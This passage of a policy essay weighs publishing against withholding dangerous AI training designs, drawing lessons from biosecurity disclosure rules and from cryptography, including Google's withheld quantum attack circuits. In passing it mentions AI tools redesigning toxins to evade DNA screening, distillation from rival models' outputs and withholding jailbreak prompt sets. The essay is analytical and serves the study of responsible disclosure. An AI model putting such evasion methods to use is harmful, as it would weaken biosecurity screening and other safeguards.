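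None of this directly measures how long a design stays secret, because a rival can match a model with different methods, or know the method and lack the chips to use it. The lag suggests that sophisticated adversaries may get a substitute for a frontier model sooner than the 13 months in Commey's baseline. But an open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas in Commey's model they find substitutes independently. If both are mostly waiting for the next open release, withholding a design delays them about equally, and its benefit depends on how much harm attackers would have done with the design during the delay and how much defenders would have prevented.

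### Rediscovery and copying

Some rivals may catch up partly by copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer abilities without revealing how the original developer produced them. Keeping a design secret does not prevent this. Limiting what users can see or ask for may help, but it does not stop a rival from working out the method independently.

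According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model's training data probably included AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be certain that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe would probably work without copying. This makes R1 a plausible case of rediscovery, helped by a strong public hint.

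The evidence on Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, points more towards copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. K3 did well on general tests but scored 32.2 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with exploiting flaws, so a copier would have had few examples to learn from. This pattern fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, because developers who concentrate on popular public tests would produce a similar one.

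If an independent researcher has described a design but trained no large model with it, others have no outputs to copy. Unless the design leaks, they can get it only by rediscovering it. An unpublished idea may therefore stay exclusive for longer than the lag between companies' products. But several people find some ideas independently at about the same time, as when Meta and a blogger found the same way to extend a context window.

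### The argument for openness

Supporters of openness expect publication to bring better scrutiny, faster defences and less concentrated power. The case for scrutiny is strong for designs. DeepSeek clarified its training data and the model's safety in response to referees, and Scientific American quotes Tunstall as saying that risks become very hard to evaluate if companies don't share this kind of information. Referees can read a paper before the public does, but the replications that reassured Tunstall depended on a public recipe. An independent researcher also has no referees and usually can't test a design at scale. The companies and governments with large clusters are best able to test it, but they are also best placed to use it in a race.

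The claim about defences is weaker. Open weights helped Hugging Face's staff because they could run a model immediately. A published training method would not have helped them during an attack. Given more time, defenders can use a good design to build cheaper or more specialised models. This helps most where they can turn a model's findings into patches, and much less against fraud or manipulation.

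Whether publication spreads power depends on how much the design costs to use. R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, and researchers elsewhere soon tried the method on other models. Publishing it made a valuable technique affordable for many more groups. By contrast, a method for cheaper first-stage training would most help the owners of the largest clusters, for the reasons given earlier. Even open weights can be too expensive for some groups to run, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for K3. Commey adds that release can narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while increasing the total capability available for harm.

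Commey observes that a company that profits from restricted access may prefer more restriction than is good for society, whether or not withholding improves safety. This is a good reason to be sceptical when a company cites safety as its reason for keeping a lucrative method secret. An independent researcher usually has no such product to protect. But if the researcher shows a design to only one large laboratory, that laboratory gets the whole advantage, and power may end up more concentrated than if the researcher had published it or told no one.

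## What can AI borrow from disclosure rules in biology?

Biologists have spent more than twenty years looking for options between publishing everything and telling no one. They have learned to vet the people who receive sensitive data, and AI researchers could do the same for some kinds of findings. Most of biology's other controls depend on funders, employers, journals or physical materials, and someone who posts an AI design from home may not need any of these.

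### The bird flu papers

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, trace later American policy to this report. It set out the risks of dual-use biology and recommended reviewing seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. It left decisions about publication largely to scientists and journals. The US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts with only advisory powers.

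The board's hardest case began in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Both teams had money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*, and the US government asked the board for advice.

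In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, because its members thought misuse could be catastrophic. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but the government never found a workable way to do so.

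In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. Fouchier's now stated more clearly that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. They concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that preparing for a pandemic depended on countries sharing information freely. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted an export licence.

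Nobody tried redaction, so the case does not show that it cannot work. Redaction needed someone to decide who was entitled to the details, and no such person or body existed. The case does show that judgements of danger can be unstable, because the board changed its mind about the same experiments in about three months. The board also gave its advice very late, after Fouchier had described the results at a conference in September 2011.

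US policy then moved the main review earlier, to when researchers apply for funding. This would not help with a lone AI researcher, who needs no grant and may have nothing to show anyone until the design is finished.

### A withheld gene and a privately funded virus

In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They believed that no existing antitoxin would work against it, so they left the gene's sequence out of their papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. They consulted federal agencies and then agreed on the omission with the journal's editors, although no law required it.

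Withholding the sequence also made it hard for others to check whether the toxin was as dangerous as the authors thought. Other government laboratories later studied the strain, and researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The sequence has since become public. The original caution was reasonable given what the authors believed, but few people could test that belief. An AI researcher who withholds a design because it seems to make training a hundred times cheaper would be in much the same position, since the saving might well not hold at scale.

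A 2018 paper described how a team at the University of Alberta had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine, had paid for the work. Critics argued that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, because the two viruses are related. Two journals more prominent than *PLOS ONE* reportedly rejected it. *PLOS ONE* sent it to a committee on dual-use research and published it after the committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

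The US rules of the time did not apply, because the laboratory was in Canada and had no US federal money for the project, and because horsepox was not among the 15 agents and toxins on the US list. The refusals by other journals made little difference either, since a paper needs only one journal to accept it, and an author can publish a blog post without any journal's approval.

### The American rules since 2025

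The US government issued further policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and combined them in a single policy in 2024. Gillum and colleagues describe a workshop at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy. Participants supported its goals but found its language so ambiguous that two institutions could apply the same rule differently.

The 2024 policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a disease agent more harmful or easier to spread and could have serious consequences for society. It also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

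The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. It bans federal funding for all dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-science research that involves countries or foreign institutions "of concern".

Some projects are not clearly dangerous but could lead to one of the outcomes on the policy's list, such as a pathogen that resists treatment or infects a new host. The government can still fund these after a review:

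1. Before applying, the lead researcher compares the project with the definitions and states the result in writing.
2. If the definitions may apply, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the researcher weigh the risks against the benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal, the researcher and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
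4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days.
5. If the agency funds the project, the committee checks it at least once a year. A researcher whose work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research has to stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers report no concern.

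These rules bind researchers who receive or apply for federal life-science money, institutions that receive it, and the agencies that provide it. A university that takes such money must also check its privately funded projects and report risky ones to its main federal funder every year. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, so employers have a strong reason to supervise. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that institutions could face claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government.

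Much of this still depends on guidance from the agencies. One passage of the policy gives them until 17 November 2026 (120 days) to issue it, and another gives them until mid-January 2027 (180 days). NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter deadline and keeps flagged projects paused in the meantime. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, which mentions a draft released on 19 August, still describes flagged projects as paused. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy on 17 November without mentioning any agency guidance, which suggests that none had appeared by the earlier deadline, though a short summary could have left it out.

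### Lists of agents or lists of outcomes

The older American policies relied mainly on lists of named pathogens and toxins. The new policy can apply to any biological agent if the research could produce one of seven outcomes with serious consequences. One is recreating an extinct agent, so the policy would probably cover a federally funded horsepox project today.

Opinions differ on whether this breadth is good. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it because no list can anticipate everything biologists might produce. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the broad categories will impede work on infectious diseases and future outbreaks. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences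 Research* (2026) calls for objective criteria so that reviewers can decide what counts as dangerous.

Disclosure rules for AI would have to list dangerous outcomes, because new training methods can't be listed in advance as known pathogens can. The list might include a large cut in the compute needed for a frontier model, or a big step towards automating AI research. The rules could also borrow the biology policy's threshold, which covers a project if experts would expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

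This test would be difficult to apply to AI designs, because small experiments often don't show whether a gain will last at scale. A strict reading would catch many posts that turn out to be worthless, and a loose one would miss designs whose value appears only at scale. Biologists have disagreed over their own definitions, so a committee would probably not settle such cases easily.

### Publication and computer work

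The 2026 policy contains little about publication. If a journal asks for sensitive research to be identified, authors must describe their precautions, any limits on information that came with the funding, and the status of their institution's review. The policy also suggests, but does not require, that journals consider special review procedures and that editors consider stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Researchers may have to agree to limits on sharing information as part of a risk plan, but the government has no general procedure for approving papers before publication.

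The U.S. Government's definition of serious consequences for society explicitly includes information hazards, meaning harm from information itself. But the government applies this definition to research with biological agents, and it exempts purely computational work unless such work involves an entity of concern. Researchers may build software and even use it to design new forms of biological agents. The rules apply once someone proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent based on the results.

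Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology instead of prohibiting funding for it. This seriously limits the policy as a model for AI, because an AI capability design consists entirely of ideas and code and has no later laboratory stage at which a similar rule could begin to apply.

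### People without federal money

The executive order was supposed to address research the government does not fund, which earlier policies had not covered, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* points out. The White House science office had 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop a strategy for this research and propose legislation where existing powers fell short.

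The July 2026 policy came more than eight months after that date and covered the subject mainly in a footnote. It states that stopping all such research will require new legislation and that a working group will explore the options. In November 2026, Jones Day still described this work as yet to be done, so the strategy seems not to have appeared.

For now, the policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to set up similar oversight, and those that don't may find it harder to get federal funding or contracts later. An amateur biologist who wants neither loses nothing by ignoring this. Amateurs are still subject to export controls and the Federal Select Agent Program, which the policy leaves in place. The program regulates the possession of listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who pays for the work. But someone working at home on an unlisted agent can avoid the whole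 review described above.

The gap may also encourage people to move. Participants in the workshop that Gillum and colleagues describe feared that risky research would move to places with less regulation. Moving would be much easier in AI, where a researcher who dislikes an employer's publication rules can leave and continue some kinds of work on rented chips.

### Vetting the recipients

Managed access means giving sensitive material only to vetted applicants. The journal editors had wanted it for the bird flu papers, and a paper published in *Science* in October 2025 by researchers at Microsoft and other organisations provides a working example.

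The researchers studied the software that DNA suppliers use to recognise orders for dangerous proteins. They found that AI tools could redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. They did this entirely on computers and did not make the proteins. Before publishing, they worked privately with suppliers and software makers to improve the screening. The improved software caught about 97 per cent of the designs judged most likely to work.

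The published paper explains the weakness and the results, but the researchers gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. They divided this material into tiers by how hazardous it was. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts considers each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The material can be released more widely if the danger passes, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS can no longer manage access.

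This avoids the worst problem with the botulinum paper, because qualified outsiders can check the claims. It still depends on the applicants keeping their promises, and the committee may trust someone from a well-known university more readily than an equally competent amateur. Each approval also creates another copy that could leak.

The arrangement worked partly because the researchers could prove that the screening had failed without publishing the sequences that defeated it, and because the people who most needed the details, the makers and users of screening software, wanted to fix the software. Many AI findings are similar. For example, someone who discovers a large set of jailbreak prompts could publish the failure rate and give the prompts only to developers and safety researchers.

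Managed access is less suited to capability designs. The dangerous part is often the idea, and a useful public summary would give it away. OpenAI's announcement of o1 described the training only in outline, and DeepSeek still released a comparable model about four months later. Vetting applicants for their ability to test a design at scale would also select the companies a cautious author might worry about. Those companies could use the method internally without breaking a promise not to publish it.

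Even so, managed access could help with the more detailed parts of a design. An author who has already described an idea could hold back the working code and training settings, which would mainly slow down groups that cannot rebuild them. A trustworthy organisation with its own chips could also test a design in confidence and tell the author whether it works. It would need enough compute for a meaningful test, good security, and no models of its own to sell. An AI version would be much more expensive than IBBIS's work with the Microsoft data, which did not need large clusters of chips. Independent researchers would also have to choose to use the service, as the Microsoft researchers chose to involve IBBIS.

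### Screening the materials

Anyone who wants to use a published biological design has to obtain physical materials, which gives biologists another way to limit the damage. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy it from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify the customer, and report flagged orders. Laboratory machines that make DNA must block jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

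This policy has the same gap as the rules on research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The organization wants Congress to cover every supplier in the American market. Nextgov reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 that also asked for mandatory screening. Under such a law, an amateur could still publish a dangerous biological design without asking anyone, but readers would find the design harder to make.

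Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Companies that rent them out could verify their customers and watch for very large training runs, whether or not the customer has an employer or a grant. This seems more promising for independent researchers than copying the grant rules, because it does not depend on the author's cooperation. It would work best for designs that need thousands of chips, though it would not cover companies and governments that already own that many. A post-training method that runs on eight chips would be much harder to spot among ordinary orders. Agent software may need no chips beyond those that already run a model for the public.

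## What can AI borrow from cryptography and computer security?

Most of biology's controls reach a researcher through an employer, a funder or a supplier. Computer security has a procedure that also works for people without any of these. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the maker time to repair it, and then publishes. AI companies can use this procedure for flaws in their products, but it fits AI designs badly. Cryptographers have tried two other approaches to dangerous results. In the 1980s, some voluntarily submitted their work to a government agency for review, and in 2026, some published a mathematical proof that a result exists but withheld the details.

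### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after a set time. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the maker of the product, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the maker.
2. A deadline starts to run. CERT/CC customarily allows 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, allows 90.
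3. The maker writes a patch and releases it.
4. Users get time to install the patch. A security company's blog post, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, gives 30 days as current best practice.
5. The finder publishes the technical details. If the maker has missed the deadline, the finder can publish anyway.

The procedure grew out of a long dispute, which Babbush and Neven (2026) summarise in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. One side held that publishing a flaw gives attackers instructions, and the other that it lets the public take precautions and pushes makers to fix their products. A deadline is a compromise. The maker gets time to fix the flaw but can't keep it secret by stalling, and the finder knows the wait will end.

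All this assumes that somebody is responsible for the flawed product, that a fix is possible, and that users will install it. Suppose an independent researcher discovers how to train frontier models with a tenth of the compute and wants to follow the procedure. There is no flawed product, so there is no maker to tell. A government office could receive a confidential report and might tighten limits on compute or warn the operators of important computer systems, but the method would still work. And since there is no patch to install, nobody could say when publication had become safe.

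A fixed delay might still help if somebody used the time. At the rates of progress given earlier, the field would take seven months to two years to achieve a tenfold gain without the publication. A 90-day embargo would therefore remove between an eighth and almost half of the head start that publication gives others.

Jailbreaks of hosted models and bugs in agent software fit the procedure much better than designs do, because the affected product has a maker who can change it. For designs, a coordinator may be the most useful thing to borrow. An independent researcher worried about a design often has nobody to ask. A body like CERT/CC could accept reports from strangers, agree on a publication date with them, and record who made the discovery first.

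### Flaws that nobody can fix

The procedure sometimes fails in computer security too. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) note that finders often postpone publication when a flaw is in hardware or when the fix requires new technical standards. They put elliptic-curve cryptography in this category. It protects Bitcoin, web traffic, electronic passports and much else, and a large enough quantum computer could break it.

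Replacements exist, but no company runs Bitcoin, so its users would have to agree on a change and then move their coins. Up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoins may be dormant, some because their owners have lost the keys. No one can install a fix for these. A warning is still useful, since the other users could decide to make the dormant coins unspendable before a thief takes them. But it is hard to say when an embargo on the details should end, because waiting until every user is safe would mean keeping them secret permanently.

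### Voluntary review in the 1980s

American cryptographers had a similar dispute with their government in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had long dominated cryptography. When university researchers began to publish powerful new methods, the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or notice that their existing codes were weak.

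Pierce (1984) recounts in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the National Security Agency (NSA) tried in 1975 to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. Two years later, an NSA employee wrote to the organisers of an engineering conference, warning that some talks could break arms export law. The agency's director denied any involvement in the letter. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

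The Patent Office also imposed secrecy orders on two inventions. One order threatened George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, with two years in prison if he disclosed an encryption device (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The other covered a cheap voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle hoped to sell. The government lifted both orders in 1978 after protests. It could therefore sometimes restrain people outside universities, but it could restrain the engineers only because they had applied for a patent.

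In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group to look for a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It recommended a trial of voluntary review instead.

Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would respond promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result. Davida was the only member to dissent from the proposal. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about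 real systems, and he feared voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It objected to two, and the parties settled both cases. Even so, the agency disliked reviewing papers that journals were already considering, and it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein says the scheme was workable because of unusual conditions: only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew one another, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency understood the subject.

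These conditions did not last. Businesses and banks wanted encryption, universities began to teach it, and more researchers entered the field. In 1984 Pierce declared that the voluntary scheme had failed and proposed that Congress pass a law authorising limited review. The field's growth was probably part of the reason, since goodwill among a few dozen colleagues does not bind newcomers. The later fights over Daniel Bernstein's source code and the encryption program PGP concerned export law instead.

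AI has many thousands of researchers, so no agency could read every paper. A voluntary scheme could cover the few laboratories that train frontier models, because they are easy to identify and their staff tend to know one another. It would miss a breakthrough posted by an unknown author unless the author submitted it. An author who already had doubts might well submit it if the reviewers answered quickly and rarely objected. Such a scheme would also do less damage than broad secrecy. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an earlier review concluded that secrecy would chill research and eventually weaken American security.

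### Google withholds its circuits

In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a secret number k. The matching public key is a point Q, which the owner computes by adding a fixed point P to itself k times. Computing Q from k is easy, but finding k from Q would take ordinary computers far too long. Shor's algorithm could find k on a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet.

Researchers measure the resources such an attack needs mainly in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, found a circuit (the full list of operations) that performs the main step of the attack with far fewer resources.

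In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he intended to publish his circuits for a quantum attack on encryption, as he had published similar work before. This time people objected that a quantum computer able to run the attack might exist within years, though he thought this unlikely, and that some companies might not replace their encryption in time. The compromise was to publish and prove how much quantum computing the attack requires, but withhold the circuits.

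Google announced the result on 31 March 2026. The attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest gate count in earlier work was about 200 million, with roughly twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could prepare in advance and then find a private key about nine minutes after the public key appears. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might have time to redirect a payment.

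Babbush and colleagues wanted to disclose the computing resources the attack required, because people who overestimated them might wait too long to change their encryption. They also needed to support their claim, since unsupported warnings can damage confidence in a cryptocurrency even when they are false. Google also consulted the US government, and Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow its example.

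### What the proof showed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Google's statement concerned point addition, the step that takes up most of the work in the attack. For each of two circuits, Google claimed to have a circuit of a certain size that added points correctly on 9,024 test inputs. It proved this as follows:

1. Google wrote a program that reads a circuit and simulates it. An ordinary computer can run the simulation because the circuits use only operations that are easy to simulate.
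2. The program computes a hash of the secret circuit, a short fingerprint that identifies the circuit without revealing it.
3. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate the 9,024 inputs. Google could not simply choose easy ones, because changing the circuit changes the tests.
4. It runs the circuit on every input, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and gates.
5. A tool called SP1 records the program's run and turns it into a short proof that anyone can check.

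If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

which is effectively zero. The circuit does not have to be perfect, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a small share of errors.

The cost of the whole attack follows from the cost of one point addition. The attack needs 28 of them, and each requires an extra 3 × 2¹⁶ gates to look up values in a table. For the circuit with fewer qubits, which uses at most 2.7 million gates, this gives

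28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million

Google rounded this up to 90 million.

This last step is a standard calculation, not part of the proof. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software pointed out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that the proof did not cover the rest of Shor's algorithm, how errors build up over 28 additions, or the estimate of physical qubits. The errors seem manageable. Even if every addition failed on 1 per cent of inputs and the failures added up, the attack would work 72 per cent of the time, and an attacker could run it again.

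Symbolic Software's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that outsiders could check Google's claim but could not study the circuit, improve it or find mistakes in the reasoning around it. The firm thought Google credible, but worried that less credible groups might later use the same method. Despite these concerns, Google's warning influenced the firm, which advised its clients to design all new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography.

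### A forged proof and an open reconstruction

In mid-April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a purported proof that a circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's software accepted it, but the circuit used about six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it as written.

Ryan had exploited two bugs in Google's program. The program did not check whether the code for each operation was valid, so he could choose codes that performed a Toffoli operation but skipped the counter. It also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output, so he could reset qubits to zero whenever he liked, which breaks the rule that quantum operations must be reversible.

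Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But until it did, nobody could distinguish a forged proof from an honest one, so readers had been relying on Google's honesty after all. A zero-knowledge proof of this kind shows only that a program accepted some secret input, so people still have to check the program. Ryan could do that because Google had published the program.

The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented a full design and working code with almost the same resource requirements. The last column of the table uses the calculation above.

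| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates per point addition | Toffoli gates for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

The new circuits needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits but about 10 per cent fewer gates. Schrottenloher also gave a version for elliptic curves over any prime field, whereas Google's proof covered only the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Like earlier researchers, he published everything so that others could reproduce the result, and he did not take part in the argument about secrecy.

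The key idea had come from Google. Point addition requires division modulo a prime number, and circuits usually do this with a version of Euclid's algorithm that takes a lot of memory. To save memory, a circuit can run the algorithm while recording only the choice made at each step, then replay those choices on another pair of numbers to get the answer. Google's team had described this technique in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025), a paper about a different quantum algorithm, which also mentioned that the technique promised significant improvements for attacks on elliptic curves. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could combine the two papers, and did not expect the method to stay secret through the year.

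Others soon went further. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to design a point-addition circuit with the lowest product of qubits and gates. By 26 July the best circuit had 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, a product less than half of Google's. The contest's task was somewhat easier than Google's, but a version adapted to the real attack needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still fewer of both than either Google circuit, though differences in counting make the comparison inexact. In November *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited an estimate of 25 to 28 million gates and 1,380 to 2,022 qubits for the whole attack.

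### Gidney's reasons for publishing openly

After the reconstruction, Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." His reasons go beyond those in the earlier paper, because he thinks the secret would have come out soon anyway.

He mentions the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information draws more attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks a well-publicised secret could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He cites a point-addition contest that people were setting up as a direct result of the paper.

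The contest is good evidence that the announcement attracted effort, but not that the secrecy did. A large drop in the resources needed to attack Bitcoin would have been news even if Google had published the circuits. Some work had also begun before the announcement. Trail of Bits mentions a design by another group that appeared only days after it, too soon to be a response, and Schrottenloher had already worked on related circuits.

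Gidney argues more persuasively that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. The proof removed the fear of a dead end, as Bostrom's discussion of replication would predict, and gave rivals exact numbers to aim for. The paper also revealed that the memory needed grows as about 4.5 times the key's length. Schrottenloher's circuits need about 4.36 times. Google could not have avoided this problem by writing a more careful proof, because defenders needed the same numbers to decide how urgently to act.

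The dates give this some support. Google's idea was public for about five months before the announcement, and nobody published a match in that time. A match appeared two months after the announcement. This is only one case, and Schrottenloher might have succeeded that summer anyway. Still, it suggests that a laboratory can keep a result to itself for longer if it says nothing, though it then warns nobody.

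Gidney's third reason is coercion. A proof reveals who has the secret, and therefore whom to threaten. This was a small risk in 2026, since no quantum computer could run the circuits. But a good AI design could be usable on the day someone steals it, and an independent researcher has no security department. Staying anonymous would lower the danger, and a zero-knowledge proof suits an anonymous author because it does not depend on the author's reputation.

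The experiment mainly showed that a proof is a poor way to hide an idea that is already in print. It did not show that withholding is useless. Nobody could have used the circuits during those two months, so neither secrecy nor publication could have changed the number of attacks.

### A fairer trial

A better experiment would use a result whose key idea had never been published. Before announcing it, the laboratory could give trusted outsiders the planned announcement and the public literature, and ask them to reconstruct the result. If they managed it in a week, there would be little point in withholding the details. The group would have to be small, because those who succeeded would know the secret.

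One result would not be enough, because some problems are easier than others. Several laboratories could take results of similar difficulty, announce some with a proof and others with only a rough cost, and keep the rest secret for a fixed period. If each laboratory deposited a hash of its result at the start, it could later show when it made the discovery. Researchers could then compare how long outsiders took to find the results in each group, and ask them which clues they used.

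The trial would also have to record what defenders did in the meantime, since a delay helps only if they use it. Even a careful trial could count only the matches that people publish. An intelligence agency that reconstructed Google's circuits in April would have had no reason to announce it, so the secret lasted at most two months.

### Could a laboratory prove an AI claim this way?

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that it can train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual compute, without revealing how. It would have to prove both that the model is good and that training it took so little compute.

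Proving that the model is good is the easier part. The laboratory could publish a hash of the weights and prove that the model with that hash reached a certain score on a test. It would have to publish the hash before the questions were known. Otherwise, it could train the model on the answers. Google's trick of deriving the tests from the hidden object would help but is not foolproof. In the ECDSA.Fail contest, some participants altered irrelevant parts of their circuits until they got a favourable set of tests.

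Proving that the training used little compute is much harder. Google's program simulated at most 17 million operations on each of 9,024 inputs, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹ in total. A frontier training run takes at least 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 60 trillion times as many. Trail of Bits notes that these proofs already take a lot of computation because the software has to prove every step. The laboratory could prove a much smaller run instead, but gains at small scale may not carry over to large models, for the reasons given earlier.

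The laboratory could also cheat without forging anything. It could start from weights it had trained elsewhere, or train on the outputs of a stronger model, and then truthfully prove that the final run used little compute. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the starting weights and the origin of the training data. Requiring random starting weights is easy, but proving that no other model wrote any of the data is much harder.

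The confidential tester suggested earlier, an organisation with its own chips, seems more practical for now. It could supply the training data itself, but it would learn the design, which a zero-knowledge proof is meant to prevent.

Any proof that convinces the public that a design exists also tells rivals that it exists, so the laboratory can only choose a smaller audience. It could show a proof privately to a government office, and some zero-knowledge proofs are built so that the recipient cannot use them to convince anyone else. The office could still leak the news, but rivals would have only a rumour. An independent researcher who mainly wants credit can do something simpler: post a hash of the design without explanation and reveal the design later. This establishes the date of the discovery while revealing almost nothing in the meantime, but it does not warn anyone of the danger.

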